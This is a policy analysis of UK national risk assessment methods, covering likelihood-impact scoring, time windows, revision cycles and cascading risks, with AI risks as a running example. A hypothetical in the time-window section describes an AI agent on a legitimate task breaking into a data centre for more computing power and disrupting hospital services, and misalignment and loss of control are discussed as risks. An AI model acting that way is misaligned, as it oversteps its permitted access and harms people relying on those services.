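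A flood and an attack that both score 3 look the same on the matrix, even though the first score may come from decades of measurements and the second from a few analysts' judgement of a hostile group. Vallance warned decision-makers against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its position on the matrix. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, doubted that the 38 risks in the 2020 register were much of a guide to prioritising resources.

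### Why a rare catastrophe can look less urgent

The committee also found a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told it that people too easily focus on likelihood and forget that some very rare events would do too much damage to ignore. An expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the chance of an event by the harm it would cause, shows how large the error can be. The figures below are invented, but the scores follow the published scales.

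| | Common, moderate event | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 20% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 500,000 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 500 |

The catastrophe has 25 times the expected deaths of the moderate event. Many organisations multiply the two scores in their own risk registers, which here gives 12 for the moderate event and only 5 for the catastrophe. Adding the scores is more defensible, because each step on either scale represents roughly a fivefold increase, but it still wrongly ranks the moderate event higher, with 7 against 6 for the catastrophe.

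The cause is the open-ended top level for impact, which covers anything above 1,000 deaths. If the thresholds for deaths kept rising fivefold, 500,000 deaths would be level 8. The catastrophe would then total 9, two more than the moderate event, and because each point represents a fivefold increase, this gives the correct ratio of 25.

The same ceiling gives 1,001 deaths and a million deaths the same score. The influenza scenario in the 2019 assessment, with 820,000 deaths, would be level 9 on the extended scale. In the 2026 register, a pandemic is in the same cell as a failure of the water supply, and the matrix alone doesn't show how much their consequences might differ. Ministers comparing risks on one page can't see the difference, though planners can find it in the detailed assessments.

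The lowest likelihood band is open-ended too, which can exaggerate the importance of very rare events. Under the older rules, a hazard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per year, or 0.005% over five years, could enter the assessment. It would score 1 for likelihood, the same as an event almost 40 times as likely.

The 2026 guide leaves two rare but catastrophic risks out of its list of what officials call the most significant risks, "based on likelihood and impact". The list includes cyber attacks on infrastructure, which score 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. It omits risks 27 and 28, which have the top score for impact but are less likely than a pandemic. Judging by the numbering in the 2023 register, these are almost certainly a civil nuclear accident in the UK and a release of radiation from a site abroad. There may be good reasons to omit them, since the nuclear industry has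 its own regulator and emergency plans, but the guide gives no reason beyond the two scores.

### Renn's six classes of risk

Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, told the Lords committee that likelihood and impact do not capture enough of a risk's character. His system adds seven indicators to the probability and extent of the damage: uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists, whether it can be reversed, how long it takes to appear, how unfairly it falls on different people, and its potential to cause social disorder. He used all nine to derive six classes of risk, named after figures in Greek mythology.

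| Class | Main features | Example given to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Damocles' sword | Low probability, high impact | Nuclear energy |
| Cyclops | High impact, uncertain likelihood | Earthquakes |
| Pythia | Highly uncertain likelihood and impact | Human interventions in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain likelihood and impact, with irreversible, persistent and widespread damage | Organic pollutants |
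| Cassandra | High likelihood and impact, but a long delay before the damage | Climate change |
| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but much more public concern than experts think justified | Electromagnetic fields from mobile phones |

The system is meant to group risks that need similar management. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it, and the Lords committee recommended it for the NSRA, perhaps with plainer names.

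AI risks would not all fit into one class. An AI-assisted cyber attack resembles a Cyclops risk, because officials have a fair idea of the damage it would do but not of how likely it is. Loss of control is closer to Pandora's box if people could not reverse it. Classifying it that way would lead officials to focus on preventing irreversible steps and keeping the means to shut systems down, even without a reliable estimate of its probability.

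However, the classes do not settle disputes about the facts. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and that public fear exceeds what the evidence supports, would call it a Medusa and recommend better communication. Officials would still have to decide whom to believe. The classes also do not show how to divide money between a Cyclops and a Pandora's box.

### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

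For its 2021 review of the NSRA method, the Royal Academy of Engineering interviewed people who manage major risks and assembled 17 case studies from industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. *Building resilience* presents the wider lessons and sets out seven principles for any organisation that assesses risk.

The principle most relevant to scoring is to "focus on impact". The Academy wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness, and less on likelihood. It accepted that a matrix can be useful, but only if its users define the uncertainty on each axis. It suggested asking decision-makers which outcome they would most regret, then concentrating the analysis on that outcome.

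This leads to what the Academy calls least-regrets planning, where planners look for measures that are worthwhile across several futures. In one of its case studies, the operator of Britain's electricity system used four scenarios running to 2050 to inform decisions about investment in the network. The scenarios differed in how quickly the country cut carbon emissions and how much society changed. The approach suits AI because planners can agree on a measure without agreeing on which future is most likely.

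The Royal Academy of Engineering said its review had made 13 recommendations, and it welcomed the progress on them when the government responded to Hallett's Module 1 report. The assessment completed in 2022 incorporated many of them. Learning from Covid-19, officials also added an impact indicator for the government's own ability to deliver services. But they said the fundamentals of the method had not changed, and the 2026 guide still plots every risk by likelihood and impact.

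### Why officials keep scoring

The government defends its scoring mainly on the grounds that it makes different risks comparable. Floods, cyber attacks and animal diseases belong to different departments, and each department has reason to think its own risk important. A common scale lets someone outside those departments compare the risks, and makes it easier to challenge a department that overstates its case.

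Scores also give ministers a basis for spending decisions. The UK government's *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment*, written when officials sorted risks into three tiers, says the assessment helped the National Security Council judge the relative importance of risks and of the capabilities needed to deal with them. It adds that higher priority does not automatically mean more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some are already well resourced.

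The defence of scoring likelihood is stronger than the Lords committee allowed. Ministers who refuse to estimate a likelihood still have to divide the budget, so they make the same judgement without writing it down, and nobody can check it. The expected-loss example also needs a likelihood to show that the rare catastrophe deserves more attention than the moderate event. The committee wanted a second matrix, showing impact against vulnerability, alongside the existing one.

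### Estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe

The defence depends on estimates good enough to compare. For AI misuse, assessors can at least ask the usual questions about an attacker's intent and means, though the means change with every new AI model. Loss of control is harder to assess because it is unclear what "intent" would mean for an AI system, and there is no base rate (a frequency in past cases) from which to calculate a probability. Assessors therefore have to rely on expert judgement.

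*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest attempts to collect expert judgement on AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. About 79% completed all three rounds.

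The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, but each estimated severity only for those in which they had declared expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

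Without additional measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With those measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks the panel rated most severe, and AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that people did not intend.

| Risk | No additional measures (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic measures |
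|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

These probabilities cover more than the chance of a million deaths. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused financial losses above $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. Worldwide losses of $100 billion are far easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

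Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures by simple arithmetic, because one event could belong to several categories. If each risk had a 10% chance, simple arithmetic would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that calculation is valid only for independent risks. The survey had no question about the combined probability.

The sample is another reason for caution. The participants worked on AI risk, and some nominated themselves, so they may be more worried than other AI experts. In the two recruitment channels that the researchers could track, only 20% of those invited completed the survey. The participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and the researchers note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

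MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The UK risk register already includes a pandemic with catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood over five years. An AI risk with those scores would therefore be among the most serious in the register, but the system already handles risks that serious.

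### What expert disagreement does to the matrix

The sceptical estimates are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, the UK would lose roughly 8,000 people in the smaller disaster and more than 6 million in the larger, but the matrix would score both 5 for impact.

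Suppose, though, that two groups of experts estimated the likelihood of the same scenario, one at 21.5% and the other at 0.01%. Their estimates would fall in the fourth and first likelihood bands. The ordinary average is 10.8%, which would put the risk in the same cell as a pandemic. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large multiples, is about 0.5%, which would put it two bands lower. The choice of average would change the risk's priority without any new evidence about AI.

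Officials could keep the single position and draw a line beside it to show the uncertainty, as the 2025 register does for individual risks. A line across four of the five bands would represent the uncertainty accurately, but it would not help anyone rank the risk. A narrow line could be worse, because the interval of 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities shows only how precisely the survey measured its panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

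Officials can still make some decisions by calculating how likely an emergency must be to justify a measure's cost. Suppose a measure would prevent £10 billion of losses if an AI emergency happened within five years. If it costs £1 million, it is worth buying at any likelihood above 0.01%, so even the sceptics should accept it. If it costs £5 billion, the likelihood would have to exceed 50%, and neither group would support it on these grounds. The disagreement matters for measures in between. A £50 million measure breaks even at 0.5%, so officials would need to examine the experts' reasons and perhaps pay for research before deciding.

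### Ranking by vulnerability or by confidence

The Lords committee's impact-vulnerability matrix would avoid much of this argument, because it measures how badly the country would cope if something happened. A group of witnesses led by the infrastructure researcher Jim Hall proposed looking for the points in infrastructure networks where a failure would cause the most disruption. For AI, officials could count the hospitals that depend on one supplier's model and test how long each could work without it. They would not need to know whether an attack, a software fault or a runaway system had caused the outage.

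Experts may also agree more easily on vulnerability. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was most exposed to each risk, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations it rated "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those it rated "moderately vulnerable". The researchers describe most of the remaining disagreement as factual, so better evidence could in principle reduce it.

However, every country has more weaknesses than it can afford to fix, and a ranking by vulnerability alone gives no reason to fix the likely failures first. For attacks, the likelihood score already includes the target's vulnerability, so officials would need to avoid counting it twice. The ranking could also miss weaknesses that only a more capable AI system would find. It would work best beside the existing matrix, as the committee intended, and would be most useful where likelihood is most disputed.

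The NSRA's confidence ratings are useful for choosing what kind of action to take, but ranking risks by them would be a mistake. Putting the best-understood risks first would always place floods above new technologies and give departments little reason to study anything unfamiliar, while the reverse order might move money from boats and hospital beds to threats that turn out to be minor. For a catastrophic risk with strong evidence, the government can match its stocks and staffing to the scenario. When the evidence is weak, it makes more sense to spend first on monitoring, research and cheap measures that would help in many emergencies, and to decide in advance what new evidence would justify spending more.

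## Time windows and how often the assessment is revised

A likelihood score needs a time period, because almost any disaster becomes probable if the period is long enough. The House of Lords committee objected to the period officials used, how rarely they updated the assessment, and how little notice they took of fast-changing risks. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

### How far ahead, how often and how fast

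The time window is how far ahead assessors look when they estimate a risk's likelihood. It affects which risks they notice and which preparations seem worth starting. The revision interval is the time between one assessment of that risk and the next, and it limits how out of date a score can become.

The committee took the phrase "velocity of a risk" from a research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The programme used it to mean how quickly a risk can go from low likelihood to high. Risk managers also use "velocity" to mean how quickly an emergency develops once it begins, which matters more to responders. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, consumers without generators lose electricity instantly and without warning in a national power outage. A pandemic, by contrast, puts pressure on health and care services for several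 years. Likelihood and impact scores don't show this difference.

A longer window gives the government time for slow work, such as passing a law or training specialists, and frequent revision keeps the scores current. Neither helps much in an emergency that develops within an hour, because responders can use only the equipment and legal powers they already have.

### The two-year window and what replaced it

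In 2021 the NSRA used a two-year window for every risk. Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the committee that a shorter period allowed "a more nuanced" account of each risk, because it is harder to predict how a risk will develop further into the future. Vallance disagreed, saying, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The two-year window was fairly new, at least in public, since the 2017 register had rated the likelihood of pandemics over five years.

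The committee recommended assessing all risks over a five-year window and repeating the assessment every year, or more often for high-velocity risks. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, the most significant risks and those with unpredictable timing.

If the annual chance of each event stays the same, moving from a two-year window to a five-year one multiplies every small probability by about 2.5 and leaves their order unchanged. This qualifies part of the committee's argument, that the two-year window led officials to underrate unlikely events. The window does affect the order when some risks are growing, and it affects which risks enter the assessment at all. Under the older rules a risk had to be a credible possibility within two years, so a danger from technology expected in three years would have been excluded, however severe it was.

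In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government accepted the longer window only in part. It agreed to assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate", but not for many malicious risks, because the uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". Assessors now look five years ahead for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones. The government did not adopt the 15-year assessment in the form the committee proposed. It chose a separate method for chronic risks, which led to the Chronic Risks Analysis.

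Malicious threats can change faster than other risks, which is a good reason to reassess them often. Faster change justifies a shorter time window only if estimates for the later years would be too poor to use.

### The same annual risk, two different scores

The two windows make likelihood scores harder to compare. An event with a constant 2% chance of happening in any year has about a 4% chance of happening at least once over two years (1 − 0.98²) and a 9.6% chance over five (1 − 0.98⁵). It therefore scores 3 for likelihood if it would be deliberate and 4 if it would be accidental.

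The table applies the same calculation to other annual probabilities, using the published likelihood bands.

| Chance in any one year | Over two years (malicious) | Score | Over five years (non-malicious) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 0.7% | 1.4% | 3 | 3.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 4% | 3 | 9.6% | 4 |
| 4% | 7.8% | 4 | 18.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 19% | 4 | 41% | 5 |

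The scores differ in four of the six rows, and the malicious risk scores lower in all four. The difference is never more than one band, because the longer window multiplies the probability by at most 2.5 and each band starts at five times the level of the one below.

The reverse problem arises when two risks have the same score. A cyber attack on infrastructure and a pandemic both score 4. If each had a 10% chance within its own window, the annual chance would be 5.1% for the cyber attack and 2.1% for the pandemic. The UK government's 2025 register describes the shared scale as allowing "like-for-like comparison between risks", but the percentages on it cover different lengths of time. Officials could largely fix this by printing an annual probability beside each score.

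### A window for harm that nobody intended

The rule assumes that assessors can tell malicious risks from accidents, which is difficult with AI agents. Suppose an agent with a legitimate task breaks into a data centre to get more computing power and shuts down services that hospitals use. It has used an attacker's methods, but nobody wanted the disruption.

The 2026 register has two new entries for data infrastructure, one for a cyber attack and one for disruption. Officials would assess the agent's break-in over two years if they treated it as a cyber attack, and over five years if they put it under disruption. For the first few days, investigators might not know whether a person had directed the agent.

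Read literally, the rule puts the agent in the five-year window because no person intended harm. But the government's reason for the shorter window, that the threat changes quickly, applies at least as well to AI agents as to terrorists. To see what officials would gain and lose with each window, suppose the chance of such an emergency is 0.6% in the first year and then stays constant, doubles every year or triples every year.

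| Annual chance after the first year | Chance over two years | Score | Chance over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6% | 1.2% | 3 | 3% | 3 |
| Doubles each year | 1.8% | 3 | 17.5% | 4 |
| Triples each year | 2.4% | 3 | 60% | 5 |

These figures are invented, but they show that Hargreaves and Vallance were both partly right. The two-year score is the same in every case, so assessors can agree on it without agreeing on how fast the danger is growing. The five-year score depends almost entirely on that rate. The two-year score is steadier because it leaves out most of what the experts disagree about.

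Five years is the better main window for an unintended AI emergency because some of the most useful preparations would take more than two years. For example, Parliament might have to create a power to disconnect systems, and hospitals would need to rebuild manual procedures that staff had stopped using. Officials should give the five-year likelihood as a range, state the rate of growth assumed for each end, and add a two-year estimate for decisions about current systems.

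Other assessments already use more than one window. *What experts say about risks*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Security, contrasts the register with the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, which looks one, two and ten years ahead. The article describes this as valuable for seeing how priorities might change. Readers of the UK register cannot tell whether a risk scored 3 is stable or rising towards 5.

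### From periodic editions to a rolling assessment

Before the reforms, the Cabinet Office produced the NSRA in complete editions, nominally every two years. According to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the register of August 2023 used an assessment that officials had completed in 2022, so the scores were already months old when the public saw them. That register remained the current edition until January 2025.

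Witnesses had asked the Lords committee for something closer to a live document. Airmic, an association of corporate insurance and risk managers, warned that organisations would otherwise compare their own risks with a register that no longer matched their circumstances. Gideon Henderson, then Defra's chief scientific adviser, agreed that officials should review risks continually but wanted a regular deadline, because without one the process "does not force action".

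The government promised in 2022 to update risks continuously "depending on greatest need", and the January 2025 register was the first to use the new process. Its list of main changes since August 2023 covers 11 of the 89 risks. Only three have a new score. Officials now rate a conventional attack on infrastructure as less likely, disruption to oil trade routes as more likely, and an outbreak of African swine fever as more harmful. For four others, including cyber attacks on health care and transport, they updated the scenario. They revised the possible variations of three more and removed the matrix for malicious drones. The list does not show how many risks officials reviewed and left unchanged.

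In practice, the dynamic assessment still works in rounds. The UK government's July 2025 update on its response to Hallett describes one round early that year, in which expert groups examined the effects on human welfare, behaviour, security and essential services. Another began in June, with specialists on economics and vulnerable people due to join. The Cabinet Office was also developing a digital version, the Risk and Insight Navigator, which would let departments update their own risks and officials analyse the connections between them, and was testing how to give departments access.

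If an update substantially raises the estimated impact of a risk, that risk becomes a priority for the National Exercising Programme, in which the government and local responders rehearse emergencies. The failure of water infrastructure appears to qualify, because officials raised it to the highest impact level in the 2026 register.

Officials were updating the NSRA "on a rolling basis" by July 2026, while the COBR Directorate monitored risks continuously, according to the UK Government (2026) progress report on resilience. A review of the method was under way, but departments will not apply its lessons until 2027. The government's public descriptions do not set a maximum age for a score or define "greatest need". A department could therefore go a long time without reassessing an awkward risk and still break no published rule.

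People outside government have gained less from the change. The government said when it announced the 2025 register that officials now updated risks "several times a year". The next register appeared on 14 July 2026, almost 18 months after the last, and the previous gap was about 17 months. Officials and local planners with access to the NSRA may see new assessments much sooner, but a business that relies on the public register must wait for the next edition.

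### How far AI moved between two registers

Two organisations publish measurements that allow a rough comparison with AI progress. Both express a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still.

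METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a wider set of tasks, mainly in software. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Both models came out between the two registers.

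The table shows how much task length would grow at three constant rates. A doubling time of four months is close to several recent estimates for METR's measurements.

| Doubling time | In the 18 months between registers | In a two-year window | In a five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 times | 8 times | 180 times |
| 4.7 months | 14 times | 34 times | 7,000 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 64 times | 33,000 times |

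The gap between registers was long enough for the length of task AI can complete to double a little over twice at AISI's earlier rate, and about four and a half times at the fastest rate in the table. Even with the annual review that the Lords committee wanted, that length would grow eightfold between reviews if it doubled every four months.

The five-year column shows the risk of extrapolating. If a system can now complete a one-hour task, growth of 33,000 times would extend that to a task requiring about 16 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested a system on a task like that, and the trend could slow long before then.

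Even the recent rate is uncertain. METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024, but about 196 days from its whole series since 2019. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by then. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so an organisation might not trust it with such work unsupervised.

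### Why the risk does not double with the capability

The likelihood of an emergency need not rise at the same rate as AI capability. Suppose an attack requires 20 hours of skilled work. Increasing an AI system's task horizon from one hour to two would hardly affect the danger of that attack, though it could make smaller attacks easier. Increasing it from 10 hours to 20 could affect the danger greatly. Once systems can do the work reliably, further progress might add little to the chance of that attack.

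Risk can also grow faster than capability. If an attack has five steps and a system succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, that figure rises to about 33%. A 60% improvement at each step has made a successful attack about ten times as likely. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the system can't retry a failed one.

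Outside testing, the danger also depends on who can use the system and what its safeguards prevent. Defenders can use similar systems to find and repair weaknesses, while hospitals and banks may become more vulnerable as they rely on AI for more of their work. A department might have to raise its score for an AI emergency in a year when the models hardly improved, because many more organisations had started to use them.

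Records of real attacks are closer to what the department needs. According to ITPro, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in one month than in the previous six combined. But some of that rise may be because victims became better at recognising AI or more willing to report an attack. A count of reports also doesn't measure the damage the attacks did.

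### Revising the assessment when the evidence changes

Because AI progress is irregular, a fixed timetable for reassessment will sometimes be too slow and sometimes create unnecessary work. In its review of the NSRA, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that organisations choose how often to reassess a risk based on how sensitive it is to changes in technology and society. It also wanted assessments updated when protective measures change, and suggested using horizon scanning and near misses to identify "trigger points" for action.

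For AI risks, a department could write down the assumptions behind its score and decide in advance what evidence would overturn them. For example, its assessment of cyber attacks on hospitals might assume that no widely available model can complete a 20-hour intrusion without expert help. If AISI found one that could, the department would have 30 days to reassess the risk and check its plans. The release of a similar open-weight model might separately trigger a reassessment, even if it was no more capable than existing models.

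An agreed rule like this would also make the government's existing commitments more precise by specifying what evidence should lead officials to reassess a risk. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control of AI, Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the government kept all risks in the register under review.

Incidents already lead to changes in the register, but the changes are slow to become public. The entry for digital resilience failure appeared two years after the IT outage it draws on. Incidents provide evidence from real conditions that tests can't reproduce. But if officials waited for incidents before revising the register, they would always be too late for the first serious one, and they might then model their next scenario too closely on it, as the health department did with SARS. Near misses are more useful triggers for revision, provided companies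 report them.

Capability thresholds can give earlier warning, but only if the tests still work at the relevant level. A trigger set at a 40-hour task would be useless if the test became unreliable at 16 hours. AI developers also control much of the evidence, so a department might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after its release. If the threshold is too high, the warning comes late, while a low one could cause so many reviews that officials stop taking them seriously. If AI affected 20 entries in the register and every doubling of capability triggered a review of each, one doubling every four months would give departments and their expert panels 60 extra reviews a year.

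Triggers also cover only changes that somebody anticipated, so Henderson's deadline should remain as a backstop. A department would reassess each AI-related risk at least once a year, even if no trigger had occurred, and sooner if a trigger required it.

Local planners have a different objection. They cannot retrain staff or renegotiate contracts every time an estimate changes, but most updates should not require this. If the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital rises from 4% to 6%, its likelihood score goes up by one, but the hospital needs the same backup procedures. If new evidence shows that such an attack could spread through the hospital's systems in ten minutes instead of two days, the hospital would need a new plan even if the likelihood stayed the same. Night-shift staff would have to disconnect systems without waiting for a manager's approval.

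## Risks that combine or cascade

In the national assessment, each risk has its own scenario, scores and lead government department. This works for emergencies that happen one at a time. But when two happen together, or one causes another, the harm can be much greater than any single department has planned for.

### Coincidence, common cause and chain reaction

Hallett took her terms from David Alexander, an expert witness on risk management. In a compound risk, several emergencies interact and do more harm together than they would separately. She described cascading risks, where one failure sets off others, as a "domino effect". How likely emergencies are to coincide depends heavily on whether they share a cause or would coincide only by chance.

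When unrelated crises happen at the same time, they mainly strain the people who have to respond. The UK Government's 2026 progress report on resilience gives a recent example. In May 2026, officials had to evacuate more than 20 British nationals after a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius, while the government was also responding to a conflict in the Middle East. Both events needed the Cabinet Office's crisis staff.

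Two emergencies are much more likely to coincide if one of them is long. Suppose two unrelated emergencies begin at random times within the same five years. If each lasts two weeks, the chance that they overlap is about 1.5%. If one is instead a two-year pandemic, the chance is about a third. Flood planners therefore have good reason to ask how a rest centre would work during a pandemic.

A heatwave is an example of a common cause. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, hot weather can strain water and energy networks, roads, railways, and health and fire services. The OPEC Fund, which finances development projects, reports that Oracle and Google cloud services failed during London's 2022 heatwave. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these failures would greatly understate the chance of them all happening in the same week.

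The power failure in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a chain reaction. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected automatically to protect their equipment. This pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more generators, until the grid collapsed. Planners can sometimes stop a chain reaction partway. For example, a backup generator at a pumping station can keep the water running during a power failure.

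### What the two inquiries found

The House of Lords committee heard evidence that essential services depend closely on one another. Jim Hall, the infrastructure researcher, described tests of the electricity system in which 40% of the failures also caused other infrastructure to fail. Work for the Environment Agency had found that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but that 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk. An assessment that counted only homes at risk of flooding would therefore miss at least 45% of homes, which could lose a service in a flood without being flooded themselves.

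The committee concluded that both the NSRA's method and the use of lead departments favoured treating risks separately. The department responsible for flooding can describe where the water will go, but other departments are responsible for the substations, phone masts and hospitals in its path. Under its 2025 Resilience Action Plan, the UK government still plans for every risk through a lead department.

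The committee wanted the NSRA to include several cascading scenarios, informed by computer models of how infrastructure sectors depend on one another. Ian Lisk, a witness on weather hazards, warned the committee that this was "not a nut that any country has cracked".

Hallett found that officials had known about the weakness before Covid-19. From 2016 they made some attempts to encourage thinking about domino effects, but the assessment still concentrated on single emergencies. In July 2019 Vallance wrote to Katharine Hammond at the Civil Contingencies Secretariat that many risks could amplify others and that the method did not capture this well enough. Hammond agreed that it was something to explore, but the pandemic began before that happened.

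Hallett was also concerned about harm caused by the response. In her example, a government restricts normal life to contain a pandemic and borrows heavily to support people financially. The cost later leaves it unable to provide health care to some people who need it. Her example is a reason to study side effects in advance rather than to avoid intervening, because doing too little about a dangerous disease can be just as catastrophic.

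In April 2022 a UK-wide board of officials acknowledged that the government's pandemic assessments still did not fully assess the risks of restrictions such as lockdown. The board said lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Hallett held the Cabinet Office unit, the health department and the Treasury jointly responsible for the gap in the assessments. She thought emergencies affecting the whole system belonged in "a wholly different category from other risks".

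She saw little improvement afterwards. The 2022 NSRA did not appear to mention interconnected risks, and she found no evidence of progress in the government's December 2023 update.

### Too many combinations to assess

The 87 standalone risks in the 2026 register make 3,741 possible pairs (87 × 86 ÷ 2) and 105,995 groups of three. At half a day each, one official would need about eight and a half years to work through the pairs and about 240 years for the groups of three. Adding an 88th risk would create 87 more pairs and 3,741 more groups of three. These figures don't account for the order of events, which matters in a cascade because a power failure that stops the water supply is a different emergency from a water shortage that stops a power station.

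Most combinations of risks do not need an assessment. For example, an outbreak of African swine fever has little to do with a cyber attack on the police. It is difficult to find the combinations that matter without checking them all. Risk owners are already supposed to note important combinations beside their risk scores, but they can only do this well if they understand systems that other departments look after.

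Hallett accepted that the analysis would be difficult and expensive but still considered it important. She cited the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2021 recommendation for a cross-government study to map how risks are connected and plan the capability needed to respond to them.

### Narrowing the search

One approach is to write a few linked scenarios, each describing an especially harmful combination of risks, such as a power failure during a cold spell. A small set would be easy to rehearse, but somebody has to think of the combinations first, and people tend to think of disasters like the last one. The "8 linked scenarios" in the 2026 register are probably only variants of single risks.

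A dependency map avoids some of this guesswork by starting with services instead of emergencies. Ten essential services have only 90 possible direct dependencies on one another, and mapping them doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. The map might show that the water company and the phone network rely on the same substation.

Software dependencies are much harder to map. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, describes an outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The immediate cause was a change that Cloudflare rushed out to protect against a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. The change triggered a hidden bug in Cloudflare's own software and affected about 28% of its traffic. Shopify, Zoom and LinkedIn were among the services that went down. Few of their customers could have included that bug in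 a map of their dependencies.

The government also needs information from each sector. Severe space weather could disable satellite navigation, communications and power supplies together, so it requires a joint plan. In *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), the National Audit Office found that the centre of government did not fully understand how sectors planned to respond, and did not always know whether they would use a specific plan or a generic one.

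With a good map, researchers can build a computer model, remove one component at a time and calculate what else would fail. Hall told the Lords committee that such models can help find weak points. The models can test thousands of failures that nobody would have thought to write into a scenario, but they can only trace effects along connections already in the data. They are also less reliable at predicting how people will behave, such as whether they will panic-buy petrol after a power failure.

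Stress tests need the least information. An organisation assumes that a service has failed, whatever the reason, and works out how long it could cope. In its 2026 guide, the UK government asks businesses whether their emergency plans would work if power and water failed at the same time. A stress test can reveal a serious weakness without any estimate of how likely the failure is, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend on fixing that weakness.

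### What the government has adopted

Some individual entries in the public register now describe cascades, which is the register's clearest change. The national power outage has the highest impact score, and the guide describes how it would quickly spread to water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Officials say they revised the entry using lessons from Spain and Portugal. The guide does not list those lessons, but it advises operators to make sure backup generators work at critical sites and to check which of their supplies depend on constant power. Both checks are necessary because a hospital's generator will eventually stop if the fuel depot has no electricity to pump more diesel.

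The new entry for digital resilience failure combines a common cause with a cascade. The outage behind it came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million devices worldwide. GARP, an association of risk professionals, uses the case to show that a systemic failure does not need an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the UK scenario, in which communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices fail.

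The guide plots this failure at a 5–25% likelihood and significant impact, in the same cell of the risk matrix as severe space weather. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that the assessment gives a range of 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact. That range covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells, so plotting the risk in a single cell makes officials look far more certain than they are.

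The register also has new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers break into data centres where several companies keep their servers, and some information takes years to restore. In the water scenario, malicious software stops a water company from seeing or controlling its equipment, and recovery takes several months. The police attack compromises investigations and cuts officers off from intelligence. All three score 5–25% for likelihood and moderate for impact, one level below the accidental digital failure.

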